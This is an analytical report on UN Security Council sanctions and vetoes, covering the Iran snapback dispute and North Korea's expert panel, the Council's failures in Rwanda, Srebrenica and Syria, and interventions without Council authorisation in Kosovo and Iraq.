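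A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's sanctions relief, which Russia said would allow more time for diplomacy. The members split the same way (United Nations, *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York (UK government, *G7 Foreign Ministers Statement on Iran Sanctions Snapback*), so accounts give both 27 and 28 September as the date.

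### The argument that snapback was void

Russia and China say that none of this had any legal effect. Russia made this case most fully at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026. According to the UN's transcript, its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the European letter was not a valid notification. He said that the three governments had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, which was supposed to come before any complaint to the Council, and that they had broken the deal themselves and so could not use the rights it gave them. On this view, the vote of 19 September restored nothing, resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October, and the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme was over.

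The first reason has some support in the deal. Under paragraph 36, a government takes a complaint to a Joint Commission of the participants and may notify the Council if the issue remains unresolved. A letter the United Nations (2025) circulated before the September vote treats that referral as the start of snapback. Russia has also held its view of the procedure since 2015, when its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, welcomed the deal's "reliable filters to resolve all disagreements".

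The Europeans had, however, started that procedure. Sievers and Daws record that the three governments referred Iran's violations to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, and that the procedure's time limit was later extended without a new deadline. Paragraph 11 of resolution 2231 does not require them to complete the procedure, though Russia can fairly say that they never did. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council in September 2025 that a notification by a participant was "all that is required", and the paragraph's wording supports her.

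The second reason rests on the old legal principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement it does not keep. Britain, France and Germany kept some missile-related sanctions in October 2023, when the deal called for lifting them, citing Iran's violations, which by then were four years old and much larger. France told the June meeting that the Europeans had done everything possible to keep applying their part of the deal, and that Iran had rejected workable proposals in 2021 and 2022. If a breach cancelled the right to complain, nearly every participant would have lost that right, and the procedure would have been useless in the kind of dispute it was written for.

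A further argument concerns the expiry date of resolution 2231. China often relies on it, and in the transcript of a later meeting China urges others to implement the resolution's "termination day measures". But this argument depends on the other arguments, because the expiry clause is in paragraph 8, which a successful snapback cancels under paragraph 12. If snapback took effect in September, no expiry clause was left to operate in October.

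The European case is stronger on the text. The UN Secretariat and the IAEA both treat the old resolutions as back in force. Nebenzia said the Secretariat broke Article 100 of the Charter, which requires UN staff to be independent of governments, when it put the committee's website and sanctions list back online. No court is likely to rule on the dispute.

### A committee with no chair and a panel with no members

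Russia and China have acted on their view by trying to block Council discussion of the sanctions, but they cannot stop it alone because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 they lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions, Dawn reported. They lost by the same margin in June.

They have much more power in the committee that oversees the sanctions, where decisions need consensus. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, but France told the June meeting that two members had blocked the latest report. The United States called that report an entirely factual account of the committee's activities. In September 2026 the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

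The quarrel has also spread to sanctions that have nothing to do with Iran. Council members assign the chairs of all the sanctions committees in a single decision. In June, Russia complained that the Europeans were holding up that decision by insisting that it include the 1737 Committee. Russia and China also voted against the Council's June programme of work because it listed the meeting.

The restored resolutions also provided for a panel of experts to investigate violations. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its members, but appointing them also requires consensus, which the Council never reached. Nichols (2026) notes in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had gone a year without a panel when the mandate came up for renewal.

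On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed a draft to extend the expert panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The vetoes ended the mandate before the panel had begun work. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on banned cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Nebenzia said the draft had no legal basis because snapback had never happened.

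China gave a more political explanation two weeks later, when the General Assembly debated the veto. According to Global Issues, China's deputy ambassador blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal, the "maximum pressure" campaign that followed, and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations. This is a reasonable complaint about American policy, but it doesn't seem to justify less monitoring, since a panel that found few violations would have helped Iran's case.

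Snapback protected the sanctions from the veto, but not the panel, whose mandate was due to end on 26 September. Russia and China could therefore block its renewal. In January 2020, Sievers and Daws had pointed out that resolution 2231 does not specify which body would manage the sanctions if they came back. They could only presume that the committee and the panel would return.

After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up a panel within the committee and would instead focus on appointing a chair and updating the list of sanctioned people and firms, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps also require consensus.

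### Who applies the Iran sanctions

Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the sanctions are "binding on every Member State" with or without a panel, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). In practice, the governments that wanted the sanctions back are applying them most actively.

Britain reinstated 121 UN listings of people and organisations, according to Wired-Gov, and the EU also restored its measures within days. In January 2026 the United States met 40 other countries in Prague to discuss how to carry out the resolutions. Several of those countries intended to take technical help from Washington, according to the American statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). In October, members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led group that tries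 to intercept shipments of weapons technology, promised to share intelligence faster and stop more cargo going to and from Iran (The Jerusalem Post, *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*). In November the G7 governments committed to keep applying the restored sanctions, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026).

The restored resolutions still help these governments. A port authority that finds banned missile parts has a duty under resolution 1929 to seize them, and can cite the Council's decision instead of an American request. That may matter to a country that has no quarrel with Iran and does not want to appear to take sides. A bank or shipping insurer may also take a UN listing more seriously than a national one.

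The main gap is in the arms embargo. Russia and China are the most likely sellers of fighter aircraft and air defences to Iran, and both say there is no embargo, so it doesn't restrict Iran's purchases very much. Sanctions also do little to limit Iran's supply of missile components if Chinese firms can export them without fear of their own government.

The effect on the nuclear programme is also hard to see. When inspectors last had a figure, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Power gave the same number of bombs for Iran's stock before the 2015 deal, but the uranium is now much closer to weapons grade. Inspectors have not been able to verify where it is since the strikes of June 2025. Russia blames the strikes for the loss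 of access, which is largely right, but Iran had built up the stock before them. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council again.

Snapback could not have fixed this quickly, and studies of other sanctions suggest that long-running ones seldom change a government's policy. It was also partly meant as a threat to keep Iran in the deal, but it failed at that too, because the American withdrawal had removed most of the economic benefit Iran stood to lose.

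### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, in goods for nuclear and missile programmes, and in luxury goods for its leaders. After a second test in 2009, the Council created a panel of experts to investigate violations. For the first ten years, the sanctions mostly targeted weapons, and ordinary trade with China continued.

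In 2016 and 2017, North Korea tested three more nuclear devices, the last far more powerful than the others, and missiles that could reach the United States. In response, the Council began to restrict the country's main sources of income and its fuel supply.

| | First limit | Limit by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal exports | 7.5 million tonnes or $400.9 million a year (resolution 2321) | Banned (resolution 2371) |
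| Refined oil imports | 2 million barrels a year (resolution 2375) | 500,000 barrels a year (resolution 2397) |
| Crude oil imports | Level of the previous twelve months (resolution 2375) | 4 million barrels a year (resolution 2397) |
| Workers abroad | No increase in numbers (resolution 2371) | All to return home by December 2019 (resolution 2397) |

The Council also banned North Korean exports of iron ore, seafood and textiles. China and Russia voted for all of these measures, although China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner and had to do most of the enforcement. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked Trump to lift the civilian trade sanctions of 2016 and 2017 in exchange for closing facilities at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. This was his main demand, which strongly suggests that the sanctions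 had hurt. Trump refused, and North Korea kept its weapons.

### Coal, oil and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea adapted steadily, according to the panel's reports. Ships carrying its coal switched off or falsified the tracking signals that large vessels must broadcast, changed their names, and passed cargo to other ships at sea. The panel's early 2020 report cited an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019, when coal exports were banned. Tankers brought in refined oil by similar means. Many workers stayed abroad after the deadline, and the panel's last report, in March 2024, cited an estimate of more than 100,000 in some 40 countries.

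According to the same report, the panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, which had brought in about $3 billion. That is roughly $430 million a year, slightly more than the Council allowed North Korea to earn from coal in 2017 before it banned the trade. Trade sanctions depend on ports and customs posts, which stolen cryptocurrency does not pass through.

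Smuggling by sea has not stopped. On 30 April 2026 the Open Source Centre, a private research group that uses satellite images and shipping data, briefed the Council on North Korea's coal and iron ore exports. The Council's own panel had closed exactly two years earlier. In the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service said the group's evidence pointed to clear violations.

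### The end of the North Korea panel

Cooperation on North Korea began to break down in 2022. In resolution 2397, the Council had said it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches that year, and the United States proposed cutting the oil caps by a quarter. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it, arguing that more sanctions would hurt civilians and make talks less likely. It was the Council's first open split over a North Korea sanctions resolution since 2006.

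The Council still needed a vote to act on its 2017 promise. If its members had written the promise like snapback, the lower caps would have taken effect automatically after the launch unless the Council voted against them, and a Western permanent member could have vetoed any resolution to block them.

The second stage followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. North Korea began sending Russia artillery shells and ballistic missiles, although the Council had banned all states from buying these weapons from North Korea. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel documented several Russian violations in its last report. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

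Russia said it objected because the sanctions had no end date. It had asked for a clause ending them after a year unless the Council renewed them, and it vetoed the panel's renewal when it did not get one. Critics of permanent emergency measures would have some sympathy with the request, but the other members had good reason to refuse. Under such a clause, Russia alone could have ended every sanction on North Korea at the first renewal, while it was buying weapons from the country.

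In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including the dispatch of more than 11,000 soldiers. Its second report estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025, about four times the old annual cap on its coal exports.

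The new team, made up of the United States and its allies, can agree on findings more easily than the panel could. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts and normally worked by consensus, so a single expert could delay or soften a finding. But the team's membership gives governments that doubt American intelligence less reason to believe its findings. The team also has no authority from the Council to ask anyone for information.

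North Korea had tested one nuclear device when the sanctions began. In 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had around 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The sanctions may well have slowed the nuclear programme and made it more expensive, but they did not stop it from advancing.

### What a voting rule can protect

Iran and North Korea have reached a similar position by different routes.

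| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Restored in September 2025; China and Russia deny it | In force since 2006; Russia has broken it without claiming that it lapsed |
| Panel of experts | Never appointed; mandate vetoed in September 2026 | Worked from 2009 until Russia's veto of March 2024 |
| Monitoring outside the UN | Under discussion in October 2026 | Eleven-state team since October 2024 |
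| New measures | Blocked in the committee | Vetoed in May 2022 |

According to the Associated Press, France said after the September veto that it would study how to ensure enforcement, and one possibility was a monitoring team like the one for North Korea, with France, Germany, Britain and the United States as members. Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that Washington was pushing for its own multilateral body by 1 October.

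Resolution 1929 could have protected the expert panel as well as the sanctions. If it had given the panel a mandate without an end date, Russia and China could not have ended that mandate by veto in 2026. Appointments would also have needed protection. Sievers and Daws describe "negative consensus", which a few sanctions committees have used. Under this practice, a proposal takes effect unless every member rejects it, so Guterres's nominees for the Iran panel would have started work in 2025. The Council already uses a similar rule when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the al-Qaeda list.

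That would produce reports, which are useful because smaller countries and private companies act on them. But no voting rule can make Russia stop buying North Korean shells or make China inspect cargo bound for Iran. Sanctions cut deeply into North Korea's trade in 2018 because China chose to enforce them at its border. The Council has no substitute for that cooperation, because a permanent member that breaks sanctions can veto any penalty against itself.

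Russia and China also have little reason to accept another snapback. They agreed to the first one in 2015, when relations were better and they expected disputes to go through the Joint Commission. The disputes of 2020 and 2025 were both about who was entitled to complain, so any future deal with Iran would probably need a trigger that is harder to dispute, such as a formal finding by the IAEA's board. The board decides by majority, with no vetoes. Russia and China might still refuse such a trigger, because Western governments have usually been able to win a majority there.

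## Why the Council failed in Rwanda, Srebrenica and Syria

The veto is largely to blame for the Council's failure to stop mass killing in Syria. Critics often blame it for the Council's other such failures too, but no permanent member cast a veto over Rwanda in 1994, and the Council had declared Srebrenica a safe area two years before Bosnian Serb forces captured it.

### Rwanda, 1994

Over about 100 days from April 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed roughly 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A UN peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, was already there to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and Tutsi-led rebels. Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, led an independent inquiry into what went wrong, and the United Nations published the report in December 1999.

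UNAMIR, the UN force in Rwanda, was weak from the start. Its commander, Roméo Dallaire, had led the planning mission, which estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, so UN officials doubted that the Council would approve 4,500 and proposed 2,548. When the Council set up the force in October 1993, it also dropped a proposal that the troops help recover illegal weapons.

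On 11 January 1994, Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. They also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the force. Dallaire wanted to seize a weapons cache within 36 hours. The UN's peacekeeping department, then headed by Kofi Annan, replied that this went beyond the force's mandate and told him to raise the matter with Rwanda's president, who did nothing.

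The United Nations inquiry faulted officials for not pressing the president and for not telling the Council about the cable, which left most Council members unaware of the warning in January. It did not fault the department's reading of the mandate, because the Council had deliberately narrowed the mandate.

Council members had no such excuse in April 1994. On 6 April, unknown attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and the killing began within hours. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day. Belgium then decided to withdraw its troops, which the informant had said was the extremists' aim, and lobbied Council members to withdraw the whole force. Nigeria proposed strengthening it instead. The United States at first said it would accept only withdrawal, while Britain and Russia preferred to keep a small force in place. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously,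 in resolution 912, to cut the force to about 270. Nigeria voted for the cut too, saying there was no political will for anything stronger.

The Council had some reason for caution. Dallaire's troops were short of water, food and ammunition, and only five of their armoured vehicles were roadworthy. Two days before the vote, he had argued for keeping at least 250 people, but he was trying to prevent a complete withdrawal. American soldiers had died in Somalia six months earlier, and Britain cited that mission as a reason not to reinforce the one in Rwanda. The inquiry still found the decision "difficult to justify".

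Eight days after the vote, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider. By then an estimated 200,000 people were dead. His representative reported on 3 May that no delegation supported forceful action. On 17 May, in resolution 918, the Council raised UNAMIR's authorised strength to 5,500 troops and imposed an arms embargo. Rwanda's government, which held an elected seat that year, voted against the embargo. By 25 July, after the rebels had won the war and the genocide had ended, UNAMIR had 550 troops.

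Governments could move faster when they wanted to. French planes landed within two days of the crash to evacuate foreigners. In June, France offered to lead its own force, and the Council authorised it under Chapter VII by ten votes, with five abstentions. The French offer made thousands of troops available, after UN officials had spent more than a month looking for troops. It also made other members uneasy, partly because France had been an ally of the government whose supporters were carrying out the genocide. Many people who spoke to the inquiry credited the operation with saving lives.

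The inquiry summed up the main failure as "a lack of resources and a lack of will". It thought a properly equipped force of 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but UNAMIR was never properly equipped. The Council held its first meeting specifically on the findings in April 2000, four months after publication (United Nations press release, 2000).

### Srebrenica, 1995

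Srebrenica was a mainly Muslim town in eastern Bosnia that Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded. On 16 April 1993, in resolution 819, the Council demanded that all sides treat it as a "safe area" free from attack. It acted under Chapter VII but gave its peacekeepers no new troops and no power to enforce the demand. In May it also declared Sarajevo and four other places safe areas.

*The fall of Srebrenica* (United Nations, 1999) gives an unusually frank history of the safe-area policy, because its author, Kofi Annan, had run UN peacekeeping at the time and was Secretary-General when he wrote it. In resolution 836 of June 1993, the Council told the peacekeepers to "deter attacks" on the safe areas and allowed states to support them with air power. The drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend" and tied the use of force to self-defence. Pakistan and Venezuela abstained, and Venezuela's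 ambassador, who had just visited Srebrenica, predicted that the areas would not be safe.

The UN's force commander estimated that he would need about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the safe areas by strength. Boutros-Ghali reported that figure to the Council but said the operation could start with a "light option" of around 7,600, backed by the threat of air strikes. He warned that this could not completely guarantee the areas' defence. The Council approved the light option, which included no additional troops for Srebrenica. The five states that had sponsored resolution 836, four of them permanent members, were unwilling to send any more of their own soldiers.

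That left air power as the main deterrent. When the Serbs attacked on 6 July 1995, the commander of the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica asked for air support. His superiors in Tuzla agreed, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request because he believed UN policy allowed air power only as a last resort. The same thing happened on 8 July. The next day, UN commanders ordered the Dutch to block the road into town and warned the Serbs that NATO aircraft would strike if they attacked the blocking position. The Serbs attacked it on 10 July, but UN headquarters in Zagreb postponed the strike. NATO planes dropped a few bombs on 11 July as the town was falling.

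Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys (Arab News, *UN General Assembly declares Srebrenica genocide remembrance day*, 2024). International courts have ruled that this was genocide.

Annan said he and his colleagues had been so reluctant to use air power because they feared that the UN would seem to have joined the war, that they would lose control of events, that aid deliveries would stop, and that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. The last fear was reasonable, since the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage that spring. The Council was also poorly informed. On 10 July UN officials told it that the shelling had stopped and that Muslim soldiers had fired on a UN vehicle. In fact the shelling had resumed and Serbs had fired on the vehicle. Nobody mentioned the requests for air support. Annan doubted that better information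 would have changed much, since many Council members had their own sources.

The United Nations report blames the Council as well as UN officials. Annan wrote that a safe area must either rest on an agreement between the warring sides or have "a credible military deterrent", and that Srebrenica had neither. After Srebrenica fell, NATO and the peacekeepers used heavy force against the Bosnian Serbs in August and September 1995, which helped to end the war. The Council had permitted air power two years earlier, so the change came from governments and UN commanders becoming more willing to use it.

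### Libya and the change of regime

The Council showed in 2011 that it could act quickly to prevent a massacre. On 17 March, Muammar Qadhafi's forces were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi, and he had reportedly promised to storm the city that night. The Council adopted resolution 1973 the same day, imposing a no-fly zone and authorising states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, while ruling out an occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and China, Russia, Brazil, Germany and India abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya*, 2011).

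NATO's air campaign stopped the advance on Benghazi but continued for seven months, until the rebels overthrew and killed Qadhafi. Russia and China said that NATO had used its permission to protect civilians to change a government. NATO governments replied that civilians would not be safe while Qadhafi's army kept attacking them. The resolution was worded broadly enough to make that arguable, but a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

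The Council first voted on Syria on 4 October 2011, while the Libyan war was still going on. President Bashar al-Assad's forces had been shooting protesters since March. Russia and China vetoed a European draft that condemned the violence and threatened further measures. According to *Russian vetoes of UN resolutions on Syria*, Russia called the text "unacceptable" and promoted its own version. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

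Libya probably hardened Russia's and China's positions, but it cannot be the whole explanation. They had jointly vetoed drafts on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, so their objection to Council action over a government's treatment of its own people predated resolution 1973. Russia also had an ally to protect in Syria, where it sold weapons and had a naval base. None of the Syria drafts they vetoed would have authorised force, and the February 2012 draft explicitly stated that it did not.

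### Eighteen vetoes on Syria

Russia had vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria by September 2025, and China joined it on ten of them. The count comes from *Security Council*, the list of vetoes kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library. Most of the entries are labelled only "Middle East", and the count leaves out one from February 2018 that concerned Yemen.

| Subject of the draft | Vetoes | Years | Joined by China |
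|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning the crackdown or threatening sanctions | 3 | 2011–12 | 3 |
| Referring crimes to the International Criminal Court | 1 | 2014 | 1 |
| Truces in Aleppo and Idlib | 3 | 2016–19 | 2 |
| Investigating or punishing chemical attacks | 6 | 2017–18 | 1 |
| Letting aid in from neighbouring countries | 5 | 2019–23 | 3 |

China vetoed all four drafts from the first years of the war, but only one of the six on chemical weapons. That pattern fits a general dislike of sanctions and intervention better than a commitment to Assad. Russia's later vetoes protected its own conduct as well as Assad's, because its air force had been bombing in Syria since September 2015.

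The aid vetoes differed from the others because they blocked drafts to renew an authority the Council had already granted. In July 2014 it had let UN convoys enter Syria at four border crossings without the government's permission, but only for a limited period, so Russia could bargain over each renewal. Both drafts that Russia and China vetoed in July 2020 had thirteen votes in favour, according to *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2022). The Council then accepted a weaker text that left one crossing open. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, the authority lapsed, and the UN had to rely on the Syrian government's consent.

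### The chemical weapons exception

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the two powers negotiated a plan in Geneva. On 27 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to co-operate in destroying its stockpile. The Council also determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace. By the following summer, Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

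The deal suited Russia because it averted American air strikes and left Assad in power. Russia also kept its veto over enforcement. The Council said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria broke the terms, but that required another vote, as did the further oil cuts it later promised for North Korea.

Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. A chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhun on 4 April 2017 killed scores of people, and eight days later Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that Assad's government co-operate with an investigation, as *Russia's vetoes of UN resolutions on Syria* reports. That autumn, UN-backed investigators concluded that the government was responsible. Russia blocked three attempts to extend their mandate, and it lapsed. The Council used Resolution 2118 to remove most of the arsenal, but it did not punish those who used the rest.

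### Would removing the veto have changed the outcome?

Removing the veto almost certainly would not have changed the outcome in Rwanda. Nigeria's proposal for a larger force would have needed nine votes, and too few members supported it. The American position may have discouraged others from pressing the matter, which lists of vetoes don't show. But when the Council did approve a larger force in May 1994, the troops did not arrive, and an earlier vote would probably have run into the same problem.

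Russia cast one veto during the Bosnian war, in December 1994, on a draft resolution about supplies crossing from Serbia into Serb-held areas. The bigger obstacles were the reluctance to bomb and a shortage of soldiers, which ending the veto would not have fixed. The 1993 attempt to exempt Bosnia from the arms embargo failed for lack of votes rather than because of a veto.

Without the veto, the Council would have adopted all 18 drafts on Syria, since each had at least nine votes, but their effects would have varied greatly. More aid would have crossed the border, because UN convoys were ready and needed only legal authority. The chemical weapons investigators could have kept working. The International Criminal Court could have opened cases, though it has no police to arrest suspects. A truce resolution would not have grounded Russian aircraft over Aleppo, and an arms embargo would have depended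 on Russia to stop supplying its ally.

The Council would have been much less likely to stop the war. That might have taken force, which Western governments were reluctant to use. The British parliament voted against air strikes in August 2013, days after the sarin attack. Restraints on the veto in cases of mass atrocity, such as the one France and Mexico propose, would therefore have given Syrians some help, though limited, if Russia had agreed to be bound by them.

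To judge how much the veto contributed to these failures, researchers would need to compare what happened to civilians in similar crises where one draft resolution with nine votes passed and another was vetoed. They would also need diplomats' records of drafts that nobody put to a vote, since a list of vetoes leaves these out. Few wars are similar enough to compare this way, and permanent members tend to veto in the cases that matter most to them, so the crises with vetoes would differ from the others even before the vote.

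### Does the Council act when no permanent member has a stake?

The Council can also fail when permanent members have little at stake. The United States and Britain had few interests in Rwanda and still resisted a larger force. Several people told the United Nations inquiry that Rwanda's lack of strategic importance to other countries was part of the problem. A permanent member without a stake has no reason to risk its soldiers, even if it has no reason to veto action. The Council seems to need at least one capable state that wants to act and no permanent member determined to prevent it. Kuwait in 1990 and Libya in 2011 met both conditions.

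States can also act for reasons other than strategic interest. The United States had little at stake in Somalia in 1992, when it led a force there to protect food aid. The deaths of its soldiers there in 1993 made it much less willing to help Rwanda, so past losses can influence a state's decisions as much as its current interests do.

Research suggests that need influences where the UN intervenes, but does not explain it alone. *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (Gilligan and Stedman, 2003) found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers to wars with more deaths, and less likely to send them to countries with strong armies. *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (Beardsley and Schmidt, 2012) examined international crises from 1945 to 2002 and found that the severity of a crisis explained UN involvement better than the permanent members' interests did, although those interests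 also mattered. *Paths to Intervention* (Binder, 2015) concluded that no single factor was enough to explain the Council's response to humanitarian crises after the Cold War. The Council responded strongly when severe suffering coincided with other conditions, such as effects on neighbouring countries, a weak target or earlier UN involvement.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need a list of all mass killings, including those the Council never discussed, and a measure of each permanent member's interests taken before the killing began. If they looked for interests only afterwards, they could too easily find one wherever the Council failed to act. They would also have to record how soon help came and whether it was adequate, because recording only whether the UN sent peacekeepers would count both Rwanda and Bosnia as cases in which the UN acted.

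## What happens when states act without the Council

When a permanent member is blocking the Security Council, a government that wants to act can either use force without the Council's permission or go to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but members can only recommend measures to keep the peace. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and NATO's 1999 war fell under neither exception.

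### Kosovo, 1999

In 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. The Council adopted three resolutions under Chapter VII. In March it imposed an arms embargo (resolution 1160). In September it found a threat to peace in the region, demanded that Yugoslavia withdraw the forces attacking civilians, and said it would "consider further action" if Yugoslavia refused (resolution 1199). In October it endorsed agreements to let in international monitors (resolution 1203). The Council did not authorise states to attack Yugoslavia in any of these resolutions, and Russia opposed giving that authorisation.

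NATO relied on these resolutions anyway. In October 1998 its secretary-general, Javier Solana, wrote to the allies that Yugoslavia had defied the Council's demands, that a humanitarian disaster was likely, and that the Council would probably not order enforcement. He concluded that NATO had legitimate grounds to threaten force and, if necessary, use it. But the Council had kept the decision on "further action" for itself. If any state could enforce the Council's demands once the Council had found a threat, authorisations under Article 42 would serve little purpose.

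NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Two days later the Council voted on a Russian draft resolution that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded an end to it. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it, and the other twelve members voted against. Seven of those twelve were outside NATO, so the vote showed political sympathy for the campaign beyond the alliance. It did not make the campaign lawful, because the Council had only declined to condemn the use of force and had not authorised it.

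After 78 days of NATO bombing, Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. In resolution 1244 the Council accepted the result of the war but did not approve the use of force. It put the province under UN administration and authorised a NATO-led force to keep order there.

The best-known verdict came from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's prime minister had set up and which was led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. In October 2000 it called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". The intervention was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it justified because diplomatic options had been exhausted and the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

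The Kosovo commission's verdict that NATO's illegal intervention was legitimate is open to dispute on the facts. Yugoslav forces expelled most of the roughly 850,000 refugees after the bombing began, and the commission accepted that the bombing had created conditions that made mass expulsion feasible. The verdict also leaves open who decides that an illegal war is legitimate. The commission saw this problem and proposed principles for future interventions, but governments never adopted them as law.

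### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain argued that the Council had already authorised the invasion of Iraq, because Iraq's violations had revived the permission to use force that resolution 678 gave in 1990. Their case depended on resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002.

| Step in the argument | Critics' objection |
|---|---|
| In resolution 678 the Council authorised force to uphold its resolutions and restore peace in the area | It gave that permission to states helping Kuwait, which was free by March 1991 |
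| Resolution 687 made the 1991 ceasefire conditional on disarmament, so it only suspended the permission | In the same resolution the Council kept the choice of "further steps" for itself |
| A material breach, meaning a serious violation, brings the permission back | The Council set the ceasefire terms, so only the Council can end the ceasefire |
| In resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" | By offering another chance, the Council put off the consequences |
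| Iraq did not co-operate fully, which was a further breach | Inspectors were still working and wanted some months more |
| The Council had only to meet and "consider" the situation, not to decide anything | The meeting would be pointless if any member could go to war whatever the outcome |

The third step had some support in practice. In January 1993 the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi military sites after the Council's president had declared Iraq in material breach, and Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali said that resolution 678 covered the raid. But the Council as a whole had endorsed that declaration, and justifying a limited raid under an old resolution requires a much narrower reading of it than justifying the overthrow of a government.

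The last step is the most doubtful. On the day of the vote, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers", and his British colleague said any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. France, Russia and China recorded their understanding that the text excluded automatic use of force. But Negroponte also said the resolution would not stop a state from enforcing the UN's demands if the Council failed to act decisively. The members could vote unanimously because they had left this question open, and an ambiguous text is a poor basis for an exception to the general ban on force.

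The British government's own lawyers disagreed about whether invading Iraq in 2003 required a new Council resolution. In a January 2003 draft, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that it did. On 7 March he told Prime Minister Tony Blair that there was a "reasonable case" for relying on resolution 1441 alone, but that a new resolution was the safest course and a court might well disagree with him. Within a week he had decided that the better view was that Britain needed no further resolution. On 17 March he gave Parliament a short written answer arguing that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorization of force, without mentioning his earlier doubts. By then Britain, the United States and Spain had given up on a new resolution, which lacked the nine votes it needed and faced a French veto. Goldsmith had advised Blair that Britain could not disregard a veto it considered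 unreasonable.

In January 2003 Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, warned ministers that Britain could not lawfully invade Iraq without a new Council decision, though his later work with Sthoeger takes a very broad view of what the Council may do. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, did not accept the advice. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned over the war.

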